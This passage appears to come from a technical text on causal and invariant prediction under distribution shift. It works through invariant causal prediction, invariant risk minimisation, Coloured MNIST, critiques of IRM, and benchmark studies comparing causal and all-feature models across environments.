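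If the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, the hypothesis for the empty set is not rejected, so the intersection of all the accepted sets is empty. This always happens with data from a single environment and, apart from chance, with two random halves of one dataset. It also happens if the environments differ only in how Y produces X₂. Such a difference can show that X₂ is not a cause, but it provides no evidence about X₁.

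Two surviving sets may also have no feature in common. Suppose a hospital records exposure to a virus twice, once from a questionnaire and once from a phone app, and the two records nearly always agree. With limited data, the tests may not reject either record as the only cause, so each record forms a surviving set by itself. Neither record belongs to both sets, so the procedure returns neither.

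Finally, the tests may reject every set, for instance because a hidden variable influences both a feature and the target, or because the true relation is curved and the model is linear. Peters and colleagues consider an empty answer safe because it contains no false claim. But the tests can also accept a wrong set when an assumption is violated. They prove that, under some conditions, the answer will still tend to contain only direct or indirect causes of the target.

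If the method leaves out a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is not a cause. Peters and colleagues also analysed data on 4,739 American pupils to find out what influences whether someone completes a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments, those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of features, the test did not reject 1,565. The only features with a clear effect were the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree. Family income did not show a clear effect, but the analysis does not establish that income has no influence.

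Distance from a college is a suitable basis for dividing the data because it was settled before the pupils finished their education. Dividing them by their later salary would be unsuitable, because a degree affects salary, and selecting cases by an effect of the target can change how the target relates to the features.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every set of features is impractical for photographs. A picture with only 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ sets of pixels, and no single pixel makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the features and test their invariance at the same time. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), trains a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

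minimise the sum over e of Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment separately.

The constraint rules out a feature such as the background if it is more reliable in one country than another, because its best weight would then differ between the two countries.

Their main example is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ from the first section. X₁ has variance v, Y is X₁ plus noise that also has variance v, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The environments differ in v. These are the best linear predictions of Y:

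| Features used | Formula | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | v/(v + ½) · X₂ | 0.67 X₂ | 0.89 X₂ |
| Both | 1/(v + 1) · X₁ + v/(v + 1) · X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂ |

Only the coefficient of X₁ is the same in both environments. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each would give about 0.29 X₁ + 0.71 X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.71. Predicting from X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 2.5, so it is less accurate as long as conditions stay as they were in training. But if v is 1 in a new environment and the noise in X₂ has a variance of 100, the ordinary rule's error rises to about 51, while the X₁ rule's error is 1.

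Invariant causal prediction would return no variables here. The coefficient of X₁ is stable, but the variance of the noise in Y differs between environments, so the tests would reject even the true cause. IRM requires only that the best prediction stay the same, so the size of the errors around it can vary.

The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, because checking it means finding the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They fix w at the number 1, so that Φ makes the whole prediction, and minimise

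the sum over e of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in that environment. For the rule 0.8 X₂, the derivative is 0.64 when v is 1 and −1.28 when v is 4. The first environment calls for smaller predictions and the second for larger ones, so the rule incurs a penalty. The derivative for X₁ is zero in both.

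For this chain, one can show that two environments are enough. A rule aX₁ + bX₂ has no penalty in an environment if

v(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

If this holds for two different values of v, both b and the expression in brackets must be zero. That leaves a = 0, which predicts nothing, and a = 1, which is the causal rule and has the lower loss.

### Coloured MNIST

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an artificial task, Coloured MNIST. Each image shows a handwritten digit, labelled 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model using only the digit's shape could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label, but used the wrong colour in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

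| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM had to identify colour as the unstable cue from the two training environments, and its accuracy came within about six points of that of a network trained without the colours. The IRM network was not perfectly invariant, especially for its most confident predictions, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to the small number of images that received such predictions.

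The task suited the method unusually well because it had only one unstable cue, the researchers knew which environment each image came from, and the cue's strength differed between the two environments.

### The number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with many unstable cues. The model has invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d_e environmental features, whose correlation with the label varies between environments. When the input is a linear mixture of all these features and the learned representation is also linear, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more than d_e training environments.

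Suppose pictures of cows and camels have two environmental features, greenness and the number of fences, each measured from its overall average. Both features have a variance of 1 within each class, and their means for camels are the negatives of their means for cows.

| Environment | Mean greenness for cows | Mean fence score for cows | Mean of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 1 | 3 | 4 |
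| Second country | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third country | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Although neither feature is stable by itself, their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in the first two countries, so a model trained there can use the sum without violating the constraint. Using it also reduces the loss, so IRM would produce a model that uses the sum rather than the animal's shape alone. In the third country, the sum predicts the wrong animal. If the training environments had included the third country, no combination of the two features would have had the same relation to the label in all three.

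Each additional environment rules out one more way of combining the features, but a photograph may have thousands of environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when there are too few environments and the environmental features are informative enough, a model that uses *only* environmental features can satisfy the constraint and even have a lower loss than one that uses all the invariant features.

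Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that having enough environments guarantees success in a linear setting, but they considered their condition pessimistic. It requires at least three environments for the chain above, although two are enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result is more discouraging because, in their model, having too few environments guarantees failure. Coloured MNIST does not contradict this result, since colour is a single unstable cue.

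### What the penalty misses

A penalty of zero does not guarantee invariance. The derivative shows only whether rescaling all the predictions would improve them. Invariance also requires that the average value of Y for any given prediction be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this gap, giving the example of a model that always predicts 0. Rescaling 0 changes nothing, so the model has no penalty even if the average of Y differs from 0. Its poor accuracy would rule it out, but they left open whether some other model could be accurate and have no penalty, yet still not be invariant.

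A small calculation shows that one can. Let Y be +1 or −1 equally often, and let each of two cues also be +1 or −1. The shape X₁ matches Y 90% of the time. The colour X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and its errors are unrelated to those of the shape. Now consider the rule

f = 0.625 X₁ + 0.331 X₂

With squared loss, the derivative is 2(E[f²] − E[fY]). Both E[f²] and E[fY] equal 0.5 + 0.331c, where c is the average of X₂·Y, so the penalty is zero however reliable the colour is. The average loss of f in training is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best rule that uses only the shape. Training with the penalty would therefore favour f over the shape rule for any λ.

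Yet f is not invariant. When the shape indicates +1 and the colour −1, f always predicts 0.29, but the probability that Y is +1 is 0.69 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. If the colour matched Y only 10% of the time, the loss would rise to 0.76. The sign of f would still follow the shape, so the size of the predictions would be less accurate but the yes-or-no answers would not be affected. With squared loss, a rule of this form exists only if the shape matches Y at least 85% of the time, so no such rule exists for the cues in Coloured MNIST.

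Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more serious version of the problem for networks that can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. They constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features when the environmental features resemble those of a training environment, and all the features otherwise. With many environmental features, almost every training example looks familiar, so the penalty is extremely small. In an environment different enough from the training environments, almost every example looks unfamiliar, and the predictor behaves like an ordinary network. If the environmental correlations are also strongly reversed there, it misclassifies nearly every example.

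*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* concludes that in this setting IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training. The proof shows that a network can have a low loss and a tiny penalty without being invariant, so these are not enough to certify invariance. But the conclusion goes further than the proof, which does not show that training would find such a network. On Coloured MNIST, a nonlinear network trained with IRM did far better than one trained the ordinary way when the correlation reversed.

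### Finding the invariant features in practice

Even if the data contain enough information to identify the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs artificial datasets in which a single combination of a few features predicts the target in every environment. An exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Any fast algorithm that reliably found the combination would also solve another search problem that the paper assumes to be intractable. The result holds even with two environments.

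The assumption resembles well-known conjectures about hidden patterns, such as the conjecture that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points planted in a large random network, but Zhou and colleagues say they have not derived it from those conjectures. The result is about the worst case, so it does not show that the problem is hard on ordinary datasets. The difficulty in their construction comes from finding the good cue among many useless ones. The spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the target differs between environments.

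Their analysis of diversity may be more useful in practice. They define γ, roughly, as the largest difference between environments in the average value of any spurious feature, among cases with the same invariant features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one class of models, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m·γ²)

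where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that are invariant, and m the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling the difference between them reduces it to a quarter. Two hospitals with very different equipment may therefore be more informative than five similar ones.

A large γ is not enough, because the environments must differ in every spurious direction. In the first two countries above, greenness and fences each differ by 2, but their sum is the same in both.

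### Sensitivity ratios

IRM has to be applied during training, but a hospital may want to check a model that it has bought. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for this situation. They choose one environment as a reference. In each of the others, they replace every patient's value for one feature with a value drawn at random from the reference environment, and measure how much the model's output changes on average. The *normalised sensitivity ratio* shows how much this change differs between environments:

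NSR = variance of the average change / (mean of the average change)²

They prove that, in a linear model with at least three environments, the ratio is zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones. The proof assumes that the environments shift the spurious features but do not change the distribution of the causal ones, as might happen if hospitals had similar patients but differently calibrated scanners. The shifts must also put the environments at unequal distances from the reference. For example, if the reference scanner is accurate, one hospital's scanner reads a unit too high and another's reads a unit too low, the ratio is zero for the spurious features too. Vlontzos and colleagues show that IRM and invariant causal prediction would detect the problem in this case, and that in some other cases the ratio detects a spurious feature that IRM misses.

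The ratio makes causal features look spurious when those features shift. Suppose age raises the risk of readmission in the same way everywhere, and a model correctly adds 0.02 to its risk score for each year of age. Patients at two hospitals are 10 and 20 years older than those at the reference hospital, and ages vary little within each hospital. Replacing the ages changes the scores by about 0.2 and 0.4, so the ratio is 0.01/0.09, or 0.11, and age looks spurious even though the model uses it correctly.

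The opposite mistake is possible outside the assumed conditions. If every hospital put the metal token on the left in 90% of its X-rays, the ratio for a linear model would be zero, even if the token's position indicated pneumonia at one hospital and not at another.

Both mistakes happen because the calculation never uses the target. For a linear model, even the weight on the feature cancels out, so the ratio measures only how the feature's distribution differs between environments. It can separate causal from spurious features only if we already know that the spurious ones are those whose distributions change. Vlontzos and colleagues recommend checking that the averages of the supposedly causal features are stable, but this requires a prior guess about which features are causal. In their data on bicycle hire, the average temperature differs between environments by 6.2 to 9.4 °C, which counts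 against treating temperature as causal even though warm weather probably does make more people cycle.

### From the observed environments to the next one

Comparing environments tests a relation only against the changes that occurred between them. In the first table of this section, the rule 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ was the same in environments A and B, and its error variance was half that of the causal rule, which uses X₁ alone, so anyone choosing the most accurate invariant rule would pick it. But its accuracy depends on how Y produces X₂, which did not differ between A and B. If the noise in X₂ has a variance of 25 in a third environment, the rule's error variance rises from 0.5 to 6.5, while the causal rule's remains 1.

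Arjovsky and colleagues prove that only a rule based on the target's direct causes is invariant under *every* change that leaves the average effect of those causes intact. A real collection of environments contains only a few such changes, so a relation can hold across all of the environments without being causal. But if the link from Y to X₂ never changes, the rule that uses both features is the better one to deploy.

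The conclusions we can draw from a relation that passes the test also depend on the data. With few patients, the test may fail to reject a relation that differs between hospitals. And if all the hospitals treat only adults, their agreement provides no direct evidence that the relation holds for children.

Adding environments helps most when they differ in the ways that the next one might. A developer who expects new scanners should therefore look for hospitals with different scanners, even just two, before collecting data from twenty hospitals with the same scanner model. But all these methods assume that the target will keep responding to its causes as before, and a vaccination campaign can break that assumption however many hospitals gave the same result.

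## Do causal features transfer better?

Many researchers expect a model that uses only the causes of its target to work better in new places than one that uses every available cue. The argument has three premises:

1. The target responds to its direct causes in deployment exactly as it did in training.
2. All other changes act on the features, and they may be of any size.
3. The data record all of the target's direct causes.

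If these premises hold, a predictor built on the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state this conclusion before testing it. In slightly simplified notation,

f_causal minimises: max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where Q ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by intervening on the features.

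The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ from the previous section, with a variance of 1 for both noise terms, shows why. Suppose a rule predicts Y as aX₁ + bX₂, and someone sets X₁ to u and X₂ to v. The expected squared error is then

((1 − a)u − bv)² + 1

Unless a = 1 and b = 0, some choice of u and v makes this error as large as one likes. The causal rule, which predicts Y from X₁ alone, always has an error of 1.

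This guarantee covers only the worst case. Under milder shifts, another rule can do much better, as the table shows for 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. In each row, a shift adds a constant s to one variable, and the variables further down the chain respond as usual.

| What the shift acts on | Error of the causal rule | Error of the rule with both features |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 1 + s² | 0.5 + 0.25s² |
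| X₂ | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25s² |

The causal rule does better only in the last row, and only if s exceeds about 1.4. In the second row, the first premise is false, and X₂ is useful because it reveals part of the change in Y.

Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations with randomly chosen linear and neural-network mechanisms. They shifted the target, the features or the confounders by amounts from 0 to 10. Using all the features gave the best accuracy except when the shift was strong and acted only on the anticausal features, in which case the causal features did better.

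### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt's main experiments used real data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each of their 16 tasks came with a natural division into environments, such as regions of the United States. They sorted the features using published research and medical advice:

- A feature was *causal* if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue.
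- The *arguably causal* set included these features, those that influence the target but may also respond to it, and those whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
- A feature was *anticausal* if the target almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set added body mass index, diet and exercise, among others. High blood pressure and past strokes were anticausal, because diabetes makes them more likely.

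In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new ones. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

Causal features did not generally make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop in a new environment. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all the features. It dropped clearly less with the causal features only when predicting deaths in hospital, because the model made the same prediction for every patient.

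Five tasks had anticausal features. On their own, these features predicted no better in training than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But in all five tasks, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.

The comparison partly reflects how many features each set contains. For deaths in hospital, the causal set had 5 features, the arguably causal set 1,445 and the full set 7,491. A deliberately cautious selection leaves out real causes, so it does not meet the third premise. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks. Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, without claiming to have refuted the theory itself. They also argue that its supporters should produce real datasets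 where causal methods succeed.

They also suggest a reason why ordinary training does so well. If every environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail when they depend on the target, as with the disease test that moved from a clinic to the wider population.

### Ordinary training on images

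Research on images had already cast doubt on methods designed for new environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight of these methods. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

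The exact results depended on the procedure for choosing each method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment. Accuracies are percentages, averaged over the choice of test environment.

| Basis for choosing the settings | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
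|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| A training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers could choose settings using labelled images from the test environment, which a developer normally lacks. Choosing settings by accuracy in the training environments favours networks that use colour whenever colour predicts well there. IRM can therefore produce a better network that the developer has no way to recognise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a procedure for choosing its settings.

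DomainBed compares training methods rather than sets of causal features, so it provides less direct evidence for the argument than the 16 tabular datasets. It does show that training for invariance is not enough to beat ordinary training on typical image benchmarks.

### Accuracy on the line

One reply is that these benchmarks could not have shown the harm that spurious cues do. Across many models, those with higher accuracy on the usual test generally also have higher accuracy after the shift, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. This pattern is surprising if models rely on spurious cues, because relying more on such a cue should raise a model's accuracy on the usual test and lower it after the shift.

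Whether a model that relies on causal features does better in a new environment depends on how much accuracy the spurious cue loses there. Suppose one model classifies digits by shape, which is right 75% of the time everywhere, and another by colour, which is right 85% of the time in training. If colour is right 80% of the time in the new environment, the colour model is still better. The shape model does better only if colour's accuracy falls below 75%. A benchmark with the smaller shift would favour the colour model, which is the right choice for that shift.

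*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. The paper's audit of leading benchmarks found that most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they do not test for reliance on spurious features, although their users think they do.

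Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide the harm. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples where the pattern breaks down. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Any search for exceptions will find some by chance, so it matters that the examples in each group also had something recognisable in common.

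The type of shift also affects which methods do well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that specialised methods have an advantage when spurious signals are few and change strongly, as in Waterbirds, but not under the subtler shifts typical of DomainBed. Even with a strong signal, the advantage can be small. In their version of Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ordinary training by 72% to 69% with 500 training images, and by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

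The audit undermines any claim that spurious cues are harmless, but it does not show that causal features would outperform them on better benchmarks. Selecting those benchmarks also risks circularity, because if researchers accept only datasets where spurious cues turn harmful, they are selecting datasets on which ordinary training does badly. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which reduces this risk because a pandemic isn't designed to make a model fail. But if the usual cues remain useful under most shifts between real hospitals or regions, developers should also take that into account when deploying a model.

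### Hidden causes

Another explanation accepts the benchmark results and blames missing variables. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, consider an unrecorded variable Z that influences both the features and the target. The probability that a model learns is then an average over the values of Z:

P(Y | X) = the sum over z of P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X)

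Even if the target Y always depends on X and Z in the same way, P(Y | X) changes whenever P(Z | X) does. A feature that indicates Z can reduce this change, whether or not the feature influences Y.

In the earlier example of daily walks, walking looked slightly harmful once doctors had prescribed it to frail patients, because the data did not record differences in frailty. Suppose the data do record who has a handrail at home, and that 90% of frail people and 10% of healthy people have one. The handrail has no effect on the heart.

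| Group | Risk in training | Risk after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| All walkers | 8% | 17% |
| All non-walkers | 34% | 16% |
| Walkers with a handrail | 15% | 20% |
| Walkers without one | 5% | 10% |
| Non-walkers with a handrail | 39% | 31% |
| Non-walkers without one | 19% | 11% |

A model that uses only walking, the causal feature, is wrong by 9 points for walkers and 18 for non-walkers. Adding the handrail as a feature cuts these errors to about 4 and 8 points. It also restores the correct order, since walkers have the lower risk both among people with a handrail and among those without.

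Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Shift Happens* that hidden causes of this kind explain Nastl and Hardt's results. In one simulation, the target rose with a feature within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data estimated a negative relationship. IRM made a similar mistake. Adding a feature that indicated the hidden cause improved the predictions.

Their experiments on eight of the real datasets support only part of this explanation. These are average accuracies in new environments, in percent, without tuning each model's settings:

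| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Simple neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

For XGBoost, nearly all of the improvement came from adding arguably causal features. The remaining features added 0.3 points, and for two of the other models they reduced accuracy slightly. Much of the benefit of using more features may therefore come from causes that the cautious selection left out.

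The evidence that hidden causes shifted in these datasets is also weak. Reddy and colleagues infer it from changes in the observed distributions, including P(Y | X), but those changes could also arise if the target responded differently to its causes. Their estimates of the shift in P(Y | X) are implausible. For seven of the eight datasets they lie between about 1.9 and 2.1, although the quantity they estimate cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target.

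### Learning to use an unstable cue

If unlabelled data from the new environment are available, a model can sometimes adapt its use of an unstable cue instead of discarding it or using it unchanged. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use the stable features to work out how the unstable ones relate to the label in that environment.

In one of their simulations, a stable cue is right 75% of the time everywhere. An unstable cue is right 95% or 70% of the time in the training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Nobody provides labels for the test environment, but anyone can count how often the two cues agree. If the unstable cue is right with probability c and the two cues make their errors independently, the share of agreement is

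0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

In the test environment the two cues agree 30% of the time, so the unstable cue's accuracy is c = 0.1. A predictor that reverses the unstable cue is then right 90% of the time, more often than the stable cue from which it learned the reversal.

The full method trains a classifier on the stable predictor's predictions, corrects for their known error rate, and combines both sources of evidence. Its accuracy in this simulation was 89.2%, compared with 74.9% for IRM and 9.9% for ordinary training.

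The calculation assumes that the two cues' errors are independent among cases with the same label. Suppose the unstable cue is right 80% of the time, and the stable cue is wrong whenever the unstable one is, as well as in another 5% of cases. They then agree 95% of the time, and the formula gives c = 1.4, which is impossible. Weaker dependence would give a wrong but plausible answer. However, the method still reached 88.6% in a second simulation that violated the assumption, so some violations do little damage.

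Results on real images were more modest. Eastwood and colleagues trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches, where their approach raised accuracy from 65.4% with ordinary training to 71.8%. All the methods performed about equally well on tissue slides from a new hospital once the researchers had tuned them properly. The approach also has to start with a stable predictor whose predicted probabilities are accurate.

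### Which premises fail

The first premise, that the target keeps responding to its causes as before, often fails outside machine learning too. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. In one of their own experiments, the task was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, and leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new environment. The skill surely influences whether the pupil gets the answer right, so including a causal feature made predictions worse. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result, and one case does not show how common the problem is.

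Benchmark results are mostly evidence about the size of the changes that the second premise allows. The theorem's guarantee covers interventions of any size. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, the changes in most benchmarks are too small or too favourable for that guarantee to be worthwhile, so the success of ordinary training on them is consistent with the theorem. That success is still evidence against expecting causal features to help under every shift.

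The third premise, that the data record every direct cause, is the hardest to satisfy. Nastl and Hardt deliberately violate it in their cautious selection, and even their full datasets probably violate it, since no survey records everything that influences a person's income or health. When a cause is missing, the case for excluding non-causal features is weaker, because some of them may indicate the missing cause.

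### Average and worst-case accuracy

How much accuracy to give up for protection against bad shifts depends on how often they occur and how much they increase error. In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, the rule that uses both features has an error of 0.5 under ordinary conditions and 6.5 when X₂ becomes much noisier, while the causal rule, which uses only X₁, has an error of 1 in both cases. The rule with both features therefore has a lower average error as long as X₂ is much noisier in fewer than one environment in twelve.

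Average accuracy is a reasonable goal when a model serves many environments, individual mistakes do little harm and someone checks the results. For example, a benefits office might use a model to decide which households should receive a leaflet about food stamps. If a feature misled the model in one region, the office would waste some postage until it noticed, so it makes sense to use every feature that improves average accuracy.

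The worst case matters more when a single failure would do serious harm or when other people control the cues. A lender whose applicants can all buy Oxford shoes faces something close to the arbitrary interventions in the second premise. Applicants can also change a cause of repayment, for example by paying off other debts, but that actually makes them more likely to repay.

Hospitals often need protection against the worst case as well. Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. But causal features alone would not have been enough in the earlier pneumonia example. Asthma influenced survival through intensive care, so a model restricted to causes could have kept the dangerous cue. To foresee the failure, the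 developers had to know that the model's predictions might change who received that care.
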